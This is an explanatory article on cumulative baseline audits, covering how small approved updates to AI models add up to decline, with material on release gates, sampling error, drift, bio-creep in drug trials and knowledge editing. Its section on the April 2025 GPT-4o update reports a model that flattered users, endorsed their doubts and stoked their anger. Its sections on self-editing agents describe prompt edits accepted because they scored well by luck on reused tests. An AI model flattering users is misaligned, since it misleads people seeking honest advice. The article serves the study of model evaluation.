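# Cumulative baseline audits: detecting slow degradation across many small approved model updates

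## What is a cumulative baseline audit?

A cumulative baseline audit is a periodic test of an AI model that is already in service. The people responsible for the model run the current version and a much earlier version, kept unchanged, on the same tasks and measure the difference in their results. They do this because developers change models often and usually judge each change against the version just before it. A change that lowers accuracy by half a percentage point will pass such a check, and so may the next one and the one after that. Comparing the current version with the much earlier one measures the combined effect of all these changes.

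The audit measures decline rather than quality, so a poor model can pass if it was equally poor at the start.

### Updates and release gates

An update is any change that can alter what a model does for its users. The most familiar kind changes the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Developers may retrain a model on newer data or fine-tune it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in about a year the company released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. A single update often combined many minor adjustments to the training process that engineers had tested separately.

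Compression also changes the weights. Quantization, the most common form, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs faster and costs less to run. Some other optimizations should in theory leave the model's answers unchanged, but Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that rounding errors build up inside a large model and that the same model can give different responses on different hardware. Even a software change that is supposed to be neutral may therefore need a test.

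Other updates leave the model's weights unchanged. Editing even one line of the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of every conversation, can matter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced users' complaints about the company's coding assistant to three changes that left the weights alone: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a faulty change to how the software kept earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, have more parts that can change. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, counts the agent's memory, its tools and the logic that coordinates them as parts of the configuration, and considers agents that propose such changes themselves. Anyone who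 wants to compare versions later has to keep the whole configuration, since the weights alone will not reproduce the old behaviour.

Before an update reaches users, it normally has to pass a release gate, a set of tests that decides whether the new version (the candidate) may replace the one in service (the incumbent). OpenAI's gate in 2025 began with automatic evaluations of mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff also spent time using the candidate, and separate tests checked its safety. The final test was a small A/B test, in which the company gave the candidate to a fraction of users and looked at their ratings and usage patterns. This A/B test is a step comparison, meaning that it compares the candidate only with the incumbent. It can show that users prefer the new version to last month's, but it doesn't measure how either compares with the version from a year ago.

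### Two ways of comparing versions

Call the original release version 0. A gate built on step comparisons tests version 1 against version 0, then version 2 against version 1, and so on along the chain. A baseline audit goes straight from one end to the other and compares version *n* with version 0. The two procedures can give very different impressions of the same history, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a gate rejects any candidate that loses more than one percentage point of accuracy to the incumbent, and that eight updates go through:

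| Version | Accuracy | Change from previous version | Change from version 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 89.3% | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 88.5% | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 88.8% | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 87.9% | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| 5 | 87.3% | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| 6 | 86.5% | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| 7 | 86.0% | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| 8 | 85.1% | −0.9 | −4.9 |

Every update satisfied the rule, and one improved the model, but version 8 makes about 15 mistakes per 100 answers, roughly 50% more than the 10 that version 0 made. Someone reading down the third column would have had no reason to object to any update, while an auditor who accepted a total loss of up to two points would have objected at version 4.

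Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) formalize this contrast in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Under their "Reset" policy, a regulator approves any modification that is acceptable relative to the most recently approved model. Under "Baseline", the modification must be acceptable relative to the first approved model. Reset permits a gradual decline that they call bio-creep, a name they took from drug trials.

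The Baseline policy is still a gate, since it determines whether a particular candidate may go live. A baseline audit is separate from the gate and runs on its own schedule, so it can detect that a model has declined even when no single update caused the decline. Some designs include both comparisons in the gate. Lonkar would require a candidate to beat the incumbent on at least one main objective and to stay close to a fixed earlier version on every protected capability. People can designate the original release or a later version as this baseline, and the choice affects what the audit can find.

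### Tolerance and measurement error

The tolerance is the largest loss a test will accept, which is one point for the gate in the table and two for the auditor. Statisticians call it the non-inferiority margin, because passing the test shows only that a candidate is not worse by more than that amount. A tolerance of zero would block any candidate that was slightly worse on one measure but much better on another, which Feng and colleagues consider overly strict in some settings. For instance, an updated program for reading brain scans might detect many more strokes but raise a few more false alarms, and most hospitals would want that version.

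The accuracies in the table are exact, but a real test contains a limited number of questions, and another set of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. The gap between the score on the questions used and the score over all such questions is the sampling error. A model that would answer 90% of all such questions correctly might get 88 right in one batch of a hundred and 93 in the next. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, calls the score on the questions used "benchmark accuracy" and the score over all such questions "generalized accuracy". An auditor will usually care about generalized accuracy, since users also ask questions that are not on the benchmark.

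The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. For a model that solves half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding test, it is about 4 percentage points, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a test of 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.7 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, which is roughly 8 points each way in the HumanEval case. Losses of the size in the table could easily fall within that interval.

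Part of this uncertainty goes away if both versions answer the same questions and the auditor compares them question by question, which is called a paired comparison. Kübler and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that measures the same patients before and after treatment. Suppose the incumbent answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the candidate 895. The candidate may have lost five questions and gained none, or lost 30 and gained 25. The first case is stronger evidence that the candidate is worse. If losses and gains were equally likely, five losses and no gains would come up about once in 32 tries, while 30 or more losses out of 55 changes would come up about three times in ten. The flip rate is the share of questions that exactly one version answers correctly, which is 0.5% in the first case and 5.5% in the second.

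Power is the probability that a test detects a decline of a given size when the decline is real. For example, a paired comparison on 1,000 questions with a 10% flip rate and a 5% false alarm rate will detect a true one-point loss only about one time in four, according to the formula that Kübler and colleagues use. It will almost always detect a five-point loss. The same set of questions can therefore be nearly useless for judging one small update but adequate for judging the combined effect of many. A finding of "no significant decline" also means little unless one knows how large a decline the test could have missed.

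### Three things called drift

People who run AI systems often say that a model has drifted, but they may mean any of three things. This loose usage is widespread, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for one phenomenon in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025). An audit has to distinguish the three, because they can all produce the same falling line on a chart but call for different responses.

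In the first case, someone changed the model and made it worse, and users may not know about the change. A company that rents a model requests it by name, but what it gets under that name can change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", where the provider delivers the same model differently, from "product drift", where the provider puts another model behind the name. Earlier audit results then no longer describe the model in use, and nothing in them shows that they are out of date. The damage may also fall outside the task that prompted the update. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, stresses that changing a model's parameters can alter its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

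In the second case the model stays the same and the world changes. This is called distribution shift, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) defines two forms of it. The inputs may change, as when a help service built for English speakers starts to receive questions in Spanish, or the right answer may change, as when a government raises a tax rate. Hospitals experienced a sudden shift in 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Between the three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and the three weeks after, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts. Wong and colleagues counted the alerts but did not check whether they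 were correct, so it is unknown whether the program had become less accurate. Some of the extra alerts may well have been right, because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

The third possibility is that the measuring instrument changed. Many companies use a second language model as a judge to score the first one's answers, and that judge is also updated. When the scores fall, the team cannot tell from the chart whether to roll back the product or distrust the judge (Li 2026, *Who Drifted*). An update can change a judge's scoring drastically. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a judge from the Mistral family gave one identical score to 93% of a fixed set of proposals after version 3.2 replaced version 3.1. Human judges change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot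 Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. For fourteen pairs of unchanged models, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

Across all the pairs of unchanged models, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes, those that picked a better answer, showed no trend in 2024, even as voters grew harder to please. This gives an auditor good reason to keep the baseline runnable and rerun it beside the current model, with the same questions and the same judge, instead of looking up its score from release. A judge that has become harsher will tend to be harsher on both models. Kaplan adds a check borrowed from laboratory scales, comparing a model with itself first to confirm that the difference is zero. Changes in the world are harder to cancel out than changes in the judge, because two versions trained at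 different times may respond to them differently.

### Global degradation

A decline can also be concentrated in one task or spread across many. Suppose a test covers ten tasks with 200 questions each. If the model loses 20 points on translation and nothing elsewhere, the average falls by two points. This loss is local and easy to see in the translation score. If the model loses two points on every task, the average falls by the same amount, but the loss is spread across the test. This is global degradation. The model gets only four more questions wrong in each task, which could easily be put down to chance, but the total of 40 across the test is harder to dismiss.

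An auditor therefore needs both the pooled score and the separate ones. Pooling adds up small losses across tasks, but it dilutes a loss confined to one area. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's test, which covered seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change although two of the seven had clearly shifted. Global degradation is the kind a release gate is most likely to miss, because when tasks are checked one at a time, no single loss exceeds the gate's tolerance.

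## How do losses too small to block an update add up?

If a release gate lets each update lower a model's score by up to *e*, then *n* updates can together lower it by up to *n* × *e*. With a one-point tolerance, ten updates can lower the score by up to ten points.

Requiring every update to improve the model on average doesn't help much. In *TAME*, a study of AI systems that rewrite their own prompts, Hamm and Zhang (2026) prove that one category of task can keep getting worse while the average rises. Suppose a model does arithmetic and formatting, and the gate accepts a candidate if the average rises by at least half a point and neither task falls more than two points below the incumbent. An update that adds three points to arithmetic and takes two from formatting will pass. Ten such updates raise arithmetic from 60% to 90% and lower formatting from 95% to 75%, while the average climbs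 from 77.5% to 82.5%.

This chain stops only because the average can't rise above 100%. If the gate requires only a tiny gain in the average, the chain can be very long, and formatting can lose most of its score. A gate that compares each task with the original version stops the same chain after a loss of at most two points. Hamm and Zhang simulated a gate that compared each category with the incumbent. The largest loss in a category grew with the number of accepted edits and reached 50 points.

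*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) proposes a gate with a separate tolerance for each group of inputs and acknowledges the same accumulation over repeated releases. It suggests comparing every release with a fixed reference, keeping a budget for the total loss, or setting a statistical target for the whole sequence. Its experiments cover single releases, so they don't test any of these suggestions.

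The product *n* × *e* is the upper limit on the total loss. The actual loss depends on how much each update degrades the model and how many updates the gate blocks.

### A small loss at the gate

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and each update in a series truly lowers its accuracy by 0.3 points. The gate has a tolerance of one point and runs a paired comparison on 2,000 questions, with a flip rate of 5%. The standard error of the measured difference is roughly the square root of the flip rate divided by the number of questions, or √(0.05 / 2,000) = 0.005. That is 0.5 points, so the typical sampling error is larger than the 0.3-point loss from each update.

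Many gates block a candidate only if it is significantly worse than the incumbent. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the measured loss has to exceed 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.8 points. An update that truly loses 0.3 points passes about 85% of the time, because it is blocked only when noise adds at least another half a point to the measured loss.

A stricter gate requires the developer to show that the loss is smaller than one point. The measured loss must be below about 0.2 points, to leave room for sampling error. The same update passes this gate about 40% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing for other losses, with the same number of questions and the same flip rate.

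| True loss | Gate blocks only a significant decline | Gate requires proof that the loss is under 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 95% | 64% |
| 0.3 points | 85% | 40% |
| 0.5 points | 74% | 26% |
| 1.0 point | 36% | 5% |

After 20 approvals, the model is at 84% under either rule. The stricter rule only slows the decline, because developers need about 50 candidates to get 20 approvals, compared with about 24 under the lenient rule. They may need fewer than 50 different candidates if they can resubmit rejected updates. If the gate draws new questions each time, a resubmitted update has another 40% chance of passing, and the chance of passing within three attempts is about 79%.

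The stricter gate's approvals were all correct, since every update lost less than a point. The lenient gate's 20 findings of "no significant decline" are weaker evidence that the model is stable than they may appear, because each test had only a 15% chance of detecting the loss.

The measured changes can also mislead, because approval favours candidates that were lucky on the test. If the gate draws new questions for every comparison, the updates that pass the stricter rule will show an average measured *gain* of about 0.2 points, although each truly lost 0.3. Anyone who added up the 20 results would think the model had improved by more than three points, when it had lost six. Under the lenient rule, the recorded losses would add up to about three points, half the true figure. Running version 20 and version 0 on the same questions avoids this problem, because nobody selected version 20 for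 its luck on that comparison.

A gate will also occasionally approve an update that loses more than the tolerance. The stricter rule lets through about one in 20 candidates that lose a full point, and the chance that at least one gets through grows with every attempt. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) shows this for AI programs that analyse data and keep changing while in use. If every proposed version is just over the limit, a check at 95% confidence will probably approve at least one within 14 attempts. At 99.5% confidence, it takes about 140 attempts. A drug regulator would take a long time to review that many, but a system that modifies itself might make them in a weekend.

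### Reusing one test set

New test questions are expensive, so developers often judge many candidate updates on the same ones. If they keep whichever scores highest, they partly select for luck. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tested how much damage this can do when an AI agent changes itself without supervision.

The agent was a small language model from the Qwen2.5 family that solved school mathematics problems, and only its system prompt could change. In each round, another language model proposed an edit to the prompt. Under the usual rule, which ZayxShawn calls "greedy", the edit was kept if the agent's score rose on a fixed set of 40 problems, where each correct answer was worth 2.5 points. The agent's word choice was partly random, as it usually is in deployed agents, so the same prompt could score differently from one run to the next.

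In the main experiment there was no real gain to be had, and an ideal rule would have left the prompt alone. The greedy rule kept 13 to 21 edits per run. ZayxShawn then checked every accepted edit on 120 separate problems, with the randomness turned off:

| Size of the model (parameters) | Edits kept per run | Share that brought no gain | Change in accuracy over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points (±3.0) |
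| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points (±7.0) |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |

Each row averages three runs, and the figures after ± show how much the runs varied. A loss of 4.9 points is about six problems out of 120, so the evidence that the smallest agent got worse is rather weak, and the evidence for the middle one is weaker. The number of pointless edits is much better supported. ZayxShawn found 12 to 16 accepted edits per run on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions, and most of those edits were useless.

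PACE replaces the greedy rule with a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and ignores problems on which both prompts succeed or both fail. On each remaining problem, it bets half the current stake that the new prompt will win. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The agent adopts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins, or ten wins if there is one loss. When the new prompt is no better than the old one, the bets are fair at best, so the stake has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. That limit holds however often one checks the stake, so the test can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20.

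With this rule, the agents kept fewer than one edit per run and their accuracy hardly changed. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well, which suggests that most of the benefit came from requiring statistical evidence at all. However, this requirement loses some improvement when real gains are small. In a variant where one edit offered a true gain of about 18 points, the greedy rule achieved the full gain, while PACE achieved about 14 points.

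PACE limits the error for each candidate separately and gives no guarantee for a whole run, so an agent that tried 200 useless edits could still adopt up to ten of them on average. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases where earlier results on the same problems influence later proposals, although ZayxShawn argues that this did little harm in practice.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to close both gaps. They distinguish three ways in which a reused test set lets useless changes through. First, choosing the best of several candidates favors lucky scores. In the running example, if eight candidates each truly lose 0.3 points and their sampling errors are independent, the best-looking one will typically show a gain of about 0.4. Second, the more tests are run, the more likely it is that a useless change will pass by chance. Third, a proposer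 that learns from earlier scores will gradually tailor its suggestions to the test questions. Hamm and Zhang cite a prompt optimizer whose accuracy was 5 to 20 points higher on the questions used for selection than on others.

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, reveals to the proposer only which candidate won, if any, and never the scores. It also divides a single allowance for error among all the possible sequences of decisions, so that with a chosen probability every change accepted during the run is a real improvement. They tested it on a program that classifies forest cover, over 200 rounds with up to eight proposals in each. Every change accepted with REUSE was an improvement, while up to 20.7% of those accepted with the other methods were not. The program's final accuracy with REUSE was within 0.04 points of the best result from the other methods, so the false improvements don't seem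 to have done much harm here. REUSE also requires larger gains as a run goes on, so small real improvements become harder to accept.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Small losses can also add up across drug trials. When an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, it is usually unethical to give patients in a trial a placebo instead. Companies therefore often run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an approved one. The new drug may still be worth having because it is safer or easier to take. But if each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, and each is slightly worse than the last, doctors may eventually prescribe one that works no better than a placebo. In 1992, the FDA was already advising companies on how to avoid this decline, known as "biocreep."

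Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of 11 trials. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the other ten compared a new drug with an approved one. A new drug had to preserve at least half of the older drug's effect. At the start, patients on placebo had the event the drug was meant to prevent at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. They counted a drug as ineffective if this ratio was 1.1 or less.

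Bio-creep was rare as long as each drug worked equally well in every trial. In the worst case, when the new drugs were much weaker on average than the first and the trials were small, 6% of the chains approved an ineffective drug. When the new drugs were only somewhat weaker, the median chain ended with a standard treatment as good as the first, and about one chain in 20 ended with a ratio of 1.29 or lower. When the share of patients who could benefit from these drugs fell steadily from trial to trial, up to 16% of chains approved an ineffective drug, and larger trials gave less protection. If the analysis also ignored the uncertainty about how well the older drug worked, the figure reached 48%.

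These results depend on what counts as creep. The figures for ineffective drugs would not include a standard treatment that had lost a third of its effect. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) used a stricter definition, which counted it as harm to approve a drug that kept too little of the current treatment's effect, as it might be for a new antibiotic against pneumonia. By that standard, the risk "may be great" even if the older drug works equally well in every trial. An auditor of an AI model needs something closer to the stricter definition, since a fall from 90% to 84% matters even though the model is far from useless.

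Evidence from real trials is mostly reassuring. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (2011), Beryl and Vach collected the results of 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments were on average slightly better than the old ones. They concluded that a decline was not imminent, "at least on average". The US Government Accountability Office looked at 18 drugs that the FDA had approved on the basis of non-inferiority trials, and its *New Drug Approval* (2010) reports no evidence of biocreep among them.

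The tests themselves may not have done much to prevent creep. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, took the tolerances and sample sizes of 174 real trials and simulated how well such trials would screen out inferior treatments. If 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard, then in the median trial a treatment that passed would still have a 56% chance of being worse. If only half were worse, about 36% of those that passed would be worse. They think the second assumption may be closer to reality, because the average difference between new and old treatments in such trials has been close to zero. Drugs have probably avoided creep largely because companies brought reasonably good candidates to trial.

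Expecting the same of AI models would be risky. FDA officials told GAO that after a non-inferiority trial the older drug would most likely remain the standard of comparison, unless the new one had proved superior. In the simulations by Everson-Stewart and Emerson, too, the comparator usually changed only when the new drug had a higher estimated effect. An approved AI update normally becomes the incumbent at once, even if it isn't an improvement, and a model can go through more updates in a year than a class of drugs does in decades. However, AI developers have the advantage of being able to rerun the original version at any time without depriving a patient of treatment.

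### When losses do not accumulate

Small losses add up to a large one only if gains do not offset them. Suppose the true effects of approved updates average zero and are typically 0.3 points in either direction. Gains and losses then partly cancel, and the typical total change grows with the square root of the number of updates. It is about 1.3 points up or down after 20 updates and about three points after 100. If every update loses 0.3 points, the total loss is six points after 20 updates and 30 after 100.

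Even a small average gain per update makes long-run decline unlikely. If approved updates gain 0.1 points on average and vary as before, the chance that the model is worse than the original is about 7% after 20 updates and well under 1% after 100. If they lose 0.1 points on average, a decline becomes almost certain as updates accumulate.

A noisy gate can still improve the model on average. In the running example, the standard error is 0.5 points, so a rule that keeps every candidate with a higher measured score will make many mistakes, but it will accept good candidates somewhat more often than bad ones. If the candidates' true effects vary by 0.3 points around an average of zero, the accepted ones will gain about 0.12 points each. With the same spread but an average loss of 0.3 points, the accepted ones will lose about 0.12 points each. Accepted candidates break even when the average loss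 across all candidates is about 0.15 points. Accepting changes on weak evidence is therefore harmful mainly when the proposed changes tend to be bad, which may be partly why the greedy rule hurt ZayxShawn's smallest agent but not the largest.

Whether updates tend to raise or lower an AI model's accuracy depends on their purpose. Developers who retrain a model to improve its accuracy will usually succeed, and later gains can offset earlier losses. Developers who compress a model to save money, or change its tone because users found it cold, aren't trying to improve its accuracy and may accept a small loss. A team under pressure to cut costs could even treat the tolerated loss as an allowance and use most of it in every update.

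Losses can also be temporary. Hamm and Zhang ran a prompt-editing loop with a real language model, without checking each category of task separately. In 13 of 30 runs, the model lost one of the categories at some point while its average score rose, but none of these losses was visible in the final prompt. Later edits presumably repaired the damage, but users of a live service would have had the worse versions in the meantime.

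## How does damage escape the checks on each update, and what must an audit measure to see it?

A release gate limits total loss only in what it measures. If no test covers a skill or habit, one update can badly damage it and still pass, and later updates can add to the damage.

### Side effects of narrow updates

Developers usually build an update for a particular purpose, such as answering medical questions better, and test it mainly for that. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) measured the effects of such updates outside their intended purpose.

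Before training each update, they wrote down which questions it should affect. After training, they put the same questions to the incumbent and the candidate and counted how often the two chose different answers outside this declared scope. They call this share the leakage, and it includes changes for the better. Measuring it only requires comparing the two versions, so a company could do it without an answer key, using ordinary questions from users.

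The test pool contained 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. The main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both open and fairly small. One update trained the model on 2,000 medical exam questions and another on 2,000 legal questions. A third used 2,000 news articles to teach an invented office rule that science and technology stories are filed under business.

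| Model and update | Answers changed inside the scope | Answers changed outside it | Share of all changes that fell inside | Change in accuracy outside | Flip rate outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 points | 7.7% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 points | 7.4% |
| Qwen, news rule | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 points | 18.0% |
| Llama, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 points | 12.6% |
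| Llama, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 points | 11.8% |
| Llama, news rule | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 points | 23.7% |

Across all runs of these updates, only about 7 to 36% of the changed answers fell inside the declared scope. Chance explains little of this, since rerunning an unchanged model in different batches changed fewer than 1% of its answers. The share was low partly because the scopes were small. Medical questions, for example, made up 18% of the pool, so changing 10% of the answers outside medicine changes more answers in total than changing 20% of those within it.

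The last two columns matter most for a release gate. For the medical and legal updates, accuracy outside the scope moved by at most 1.3 points, while 7 to 13% of the answers there switched between right and wrong. On Qwen, the medical update corrected about 4.4% of the out-of-scope answers and made about 3.3% wrong, so a gate that checked average accuracy on other subjects would have recorded a small gain. A law firm that had tested the old version on its own questions might still find that some answers it relied on were now wrong.

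An overall improvement in a malware detector can also hide new failures to catch old threats. In experiments that Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) reported in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, updated detectors missed as much as 3 to 6% of the malware that their previous versions had caught. An equal gain elsewhere may not make up for this loss, because attackers reuse old malware with slight modifications.

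The news rule did obvious damage, but it showed only on questions outside the news. On the news questions the update succeeded, and the models refiled about 83% more of the science and technology stories under business. The damage came from the training data, which always listed business as option C and science as option D, so the models partly learned to prefer C to D whatever the question. More than 80% of the answers that changed outside the update's scope changed to C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, the loss of accuracy disappeared and leakage on Qwen fell from 21.8% to 7.9%.

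Usama and Qadir also tested ten versions of these models that other people had fine-tuned and published. These gave different answers from the original models on 6 to 14% of the questions, while accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. A version adapted to Russian changed 14% of the answers to English questions. So large side effects don't seem to be limited to the updates that Usama and Qadir trained themselves.

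Side effects can build up over a chain of updates. Usama and Qadir applied four updates in a row, including one that changed individual facts, and compared the final model with the original, as a baseline audit would. Outside the declared scopes of all four updates, 19% of Qwen's answers and 41% of Llama's had changed. These figures count every change, whether or not it made the answer worse. Penalizing the model during training for departing from its earlier answers kept the figures to about 4% and 6%. A developer could also approve an update only if it changes few answers outside its declared scope.

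### Changes that do harm together

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well on its tests, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please at the expense of honesty or good advice is called sycophancy. OpenAI considered it a safety concern because many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

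The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One added a reward signal, a score used in training to favour some answers over others, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

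Changes that are harmless individually can do harm in combination. Suppose a flattering answer scores two points below an honest one under the main signal, and each of three changes adds a point to the flattering answer. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores one point lower, so training continues to favour honesty, but with all three it scores one point higher. Testing each change separately would therefore miss the problem, which only a test of the combined model could detect.

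OpenAI tested the combined model, and the automatic evaluations generally looked good. The small group of users who tried it in the A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. Managers gave the good test results more weight than the unease of a few people, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

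The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

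A baseline audit that compared the new version with the GPT-4o of May 2024 on all the same evaluations would presumably have missed the fault too. With a sycophancy test, an ordinary comparison with the previous version might well have caught it, because the change was large and came in a single release. A comparison with an older version would have helped further only if earlier updates had already made the model more eager to please. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but OpenAI didn't report any measurements of it in earlier versions. The case is good evidence that a missing test can let a fault through an elaborate gate, but it isn't an example of creep.

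### Many updates of the same kind

Some developers keep training a finished model on new documents to teach it new facts, which is called continual post-training. In *Retrievable Gradients*, Su, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, in stages, on 10,000 documents. After each stage, they asked the model 300 questions from each of three collections. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

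| Documents so far | 2Wiki | CWQ | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 27.1 | 43.3 | 21.7 | 30.7 |
| 5,000 | 28.3 | 44.6 | 21.4 | 31.4 |
| 7,500 | 27.4 | 45.7 | 22.5 | 31.9 |
| 10,000 | 20.3 | 45.9 | 17.3 | 27.8 |

Su and colleagues think the fall comes from changes accumulating in the weights. But the average score rose twice and then dropped four points at the last stage, and one of the three scores never fell, so this doesn't look like a slow decline. A gate that allowed the average to drop by no more than one point would have approved the second and third stages and blocked the fourth.

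Before any of this training, the original model averaged 34.2 in the main experiment, which used 1,000 questions from each collection. This score is only roughly comparable with the later ones because the number of questions differs, but it suggests that the model had lost about three points by the end of the first stage, and that the next two stages looked like progress only because they started from a damaged version. An auditor who used the version after 2,500 documents as the baseline would have missed this loss.

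Knowledge editing involves much longer chains. Each edit changes a single fact in a model, such as the name of a country's president, by slightly adjusting the weights that seem to store it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made up to 10,000 such edits to a Llama-3 model with two well-known methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. When they made the edits one after another, both methods had failed by about 2,000 edits. The edits no longer worked reliably, and the model had become much worse at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, a task unrelated to the edited facts. When they made all the edits in one batch, the model still worked after 10,000.

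The number of edits was therefore not the problem in itself. A batch calculation starts from the original weights and balances all the new facts against the knowledge already stored in them, while a sequential method starts each calculation from the weights left by the last edit. For the simplest sequential methods, Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case change in the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. If the method takes earlier edits into account, the growth is logarithmic, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 edits adds only as much as going from 100 to 1,000 did. With batch editing, the worst-case change doesn't grow at all. They also derive a sequential method that keeps the original weights in the calculation at every step, so in theory it produces exactly the same weights as a single batch.

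Damage can also grow faster than the number of edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which edits enlarge the weights and larger weights lead to larger edits. In its experiments with MEMIT, the edited weights grew roughly exponentially. If each edit enlarged them by 0.1%, they would be 2.7 times as large after 1,000 edits and almost 150 times as large after 5,000. An auditor who saw a small decline after 1,000 edits and expected the same from the next 1,000 could therefore badly underestimate the damage. Scaling every edit to a size measured on the unedited model broke the loop, and performance then showed no clear decline over 20,877 edits.

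Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that a model's general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant patterns in its weights, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt these patterns. Editing facts can therefore harm many unrelated tasks at once, such as judging film reviews.

How many edits a model can tolerate depends heavily on the editing method. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), 100 medical edits with MEMIT left Llama models producing random punctuation, and their scores on general knowledge and school mathematics fell to zero. AlphaEdit preserved most of the models' general abilities. In *HiEdit* (2026), scores on most general language tasks fell sharply after 5,000 edits with the older methods, while a new method kept most scores close to those of the unedited model after 10,000. *More Edits,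 More Stable* (2026) reports three methods that kept scores largely stable on five such tasks through 30,000 edits. The models may have lost abilities that those five short tasks don't measure, but the results show that a model can go through a long series of edits without collapsing.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, provide further evidence that decline is not inevitable. They deliberately spoiled 10% of the training data for a model that identifies bird species in photographs, then removed the bad data in ten rounds. Full retraining after every round would have been slow, so they used a formula to estimate what the weights would have been without the bad data. Each estimate built on the previous one, so errors could have accumulated, but they did not. When the bad data were wrongly labelled photographs, accuracy rose from about 77.3% to 79.6%,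 and the final gap between the estimated model and a fully retrained one was less than 0.2 points. When the bad data concerned features such as wing colour, the gap was wider but stayed constant.

This is limited evidence about ordinary updates, because every round removed something harmful, which made improvement likely, and ten rounds are few compared with thousands of edits. The experiment does show that errors from approximate updates need not accumulate, so a developer has reason to measure accumulation rather than assume it.

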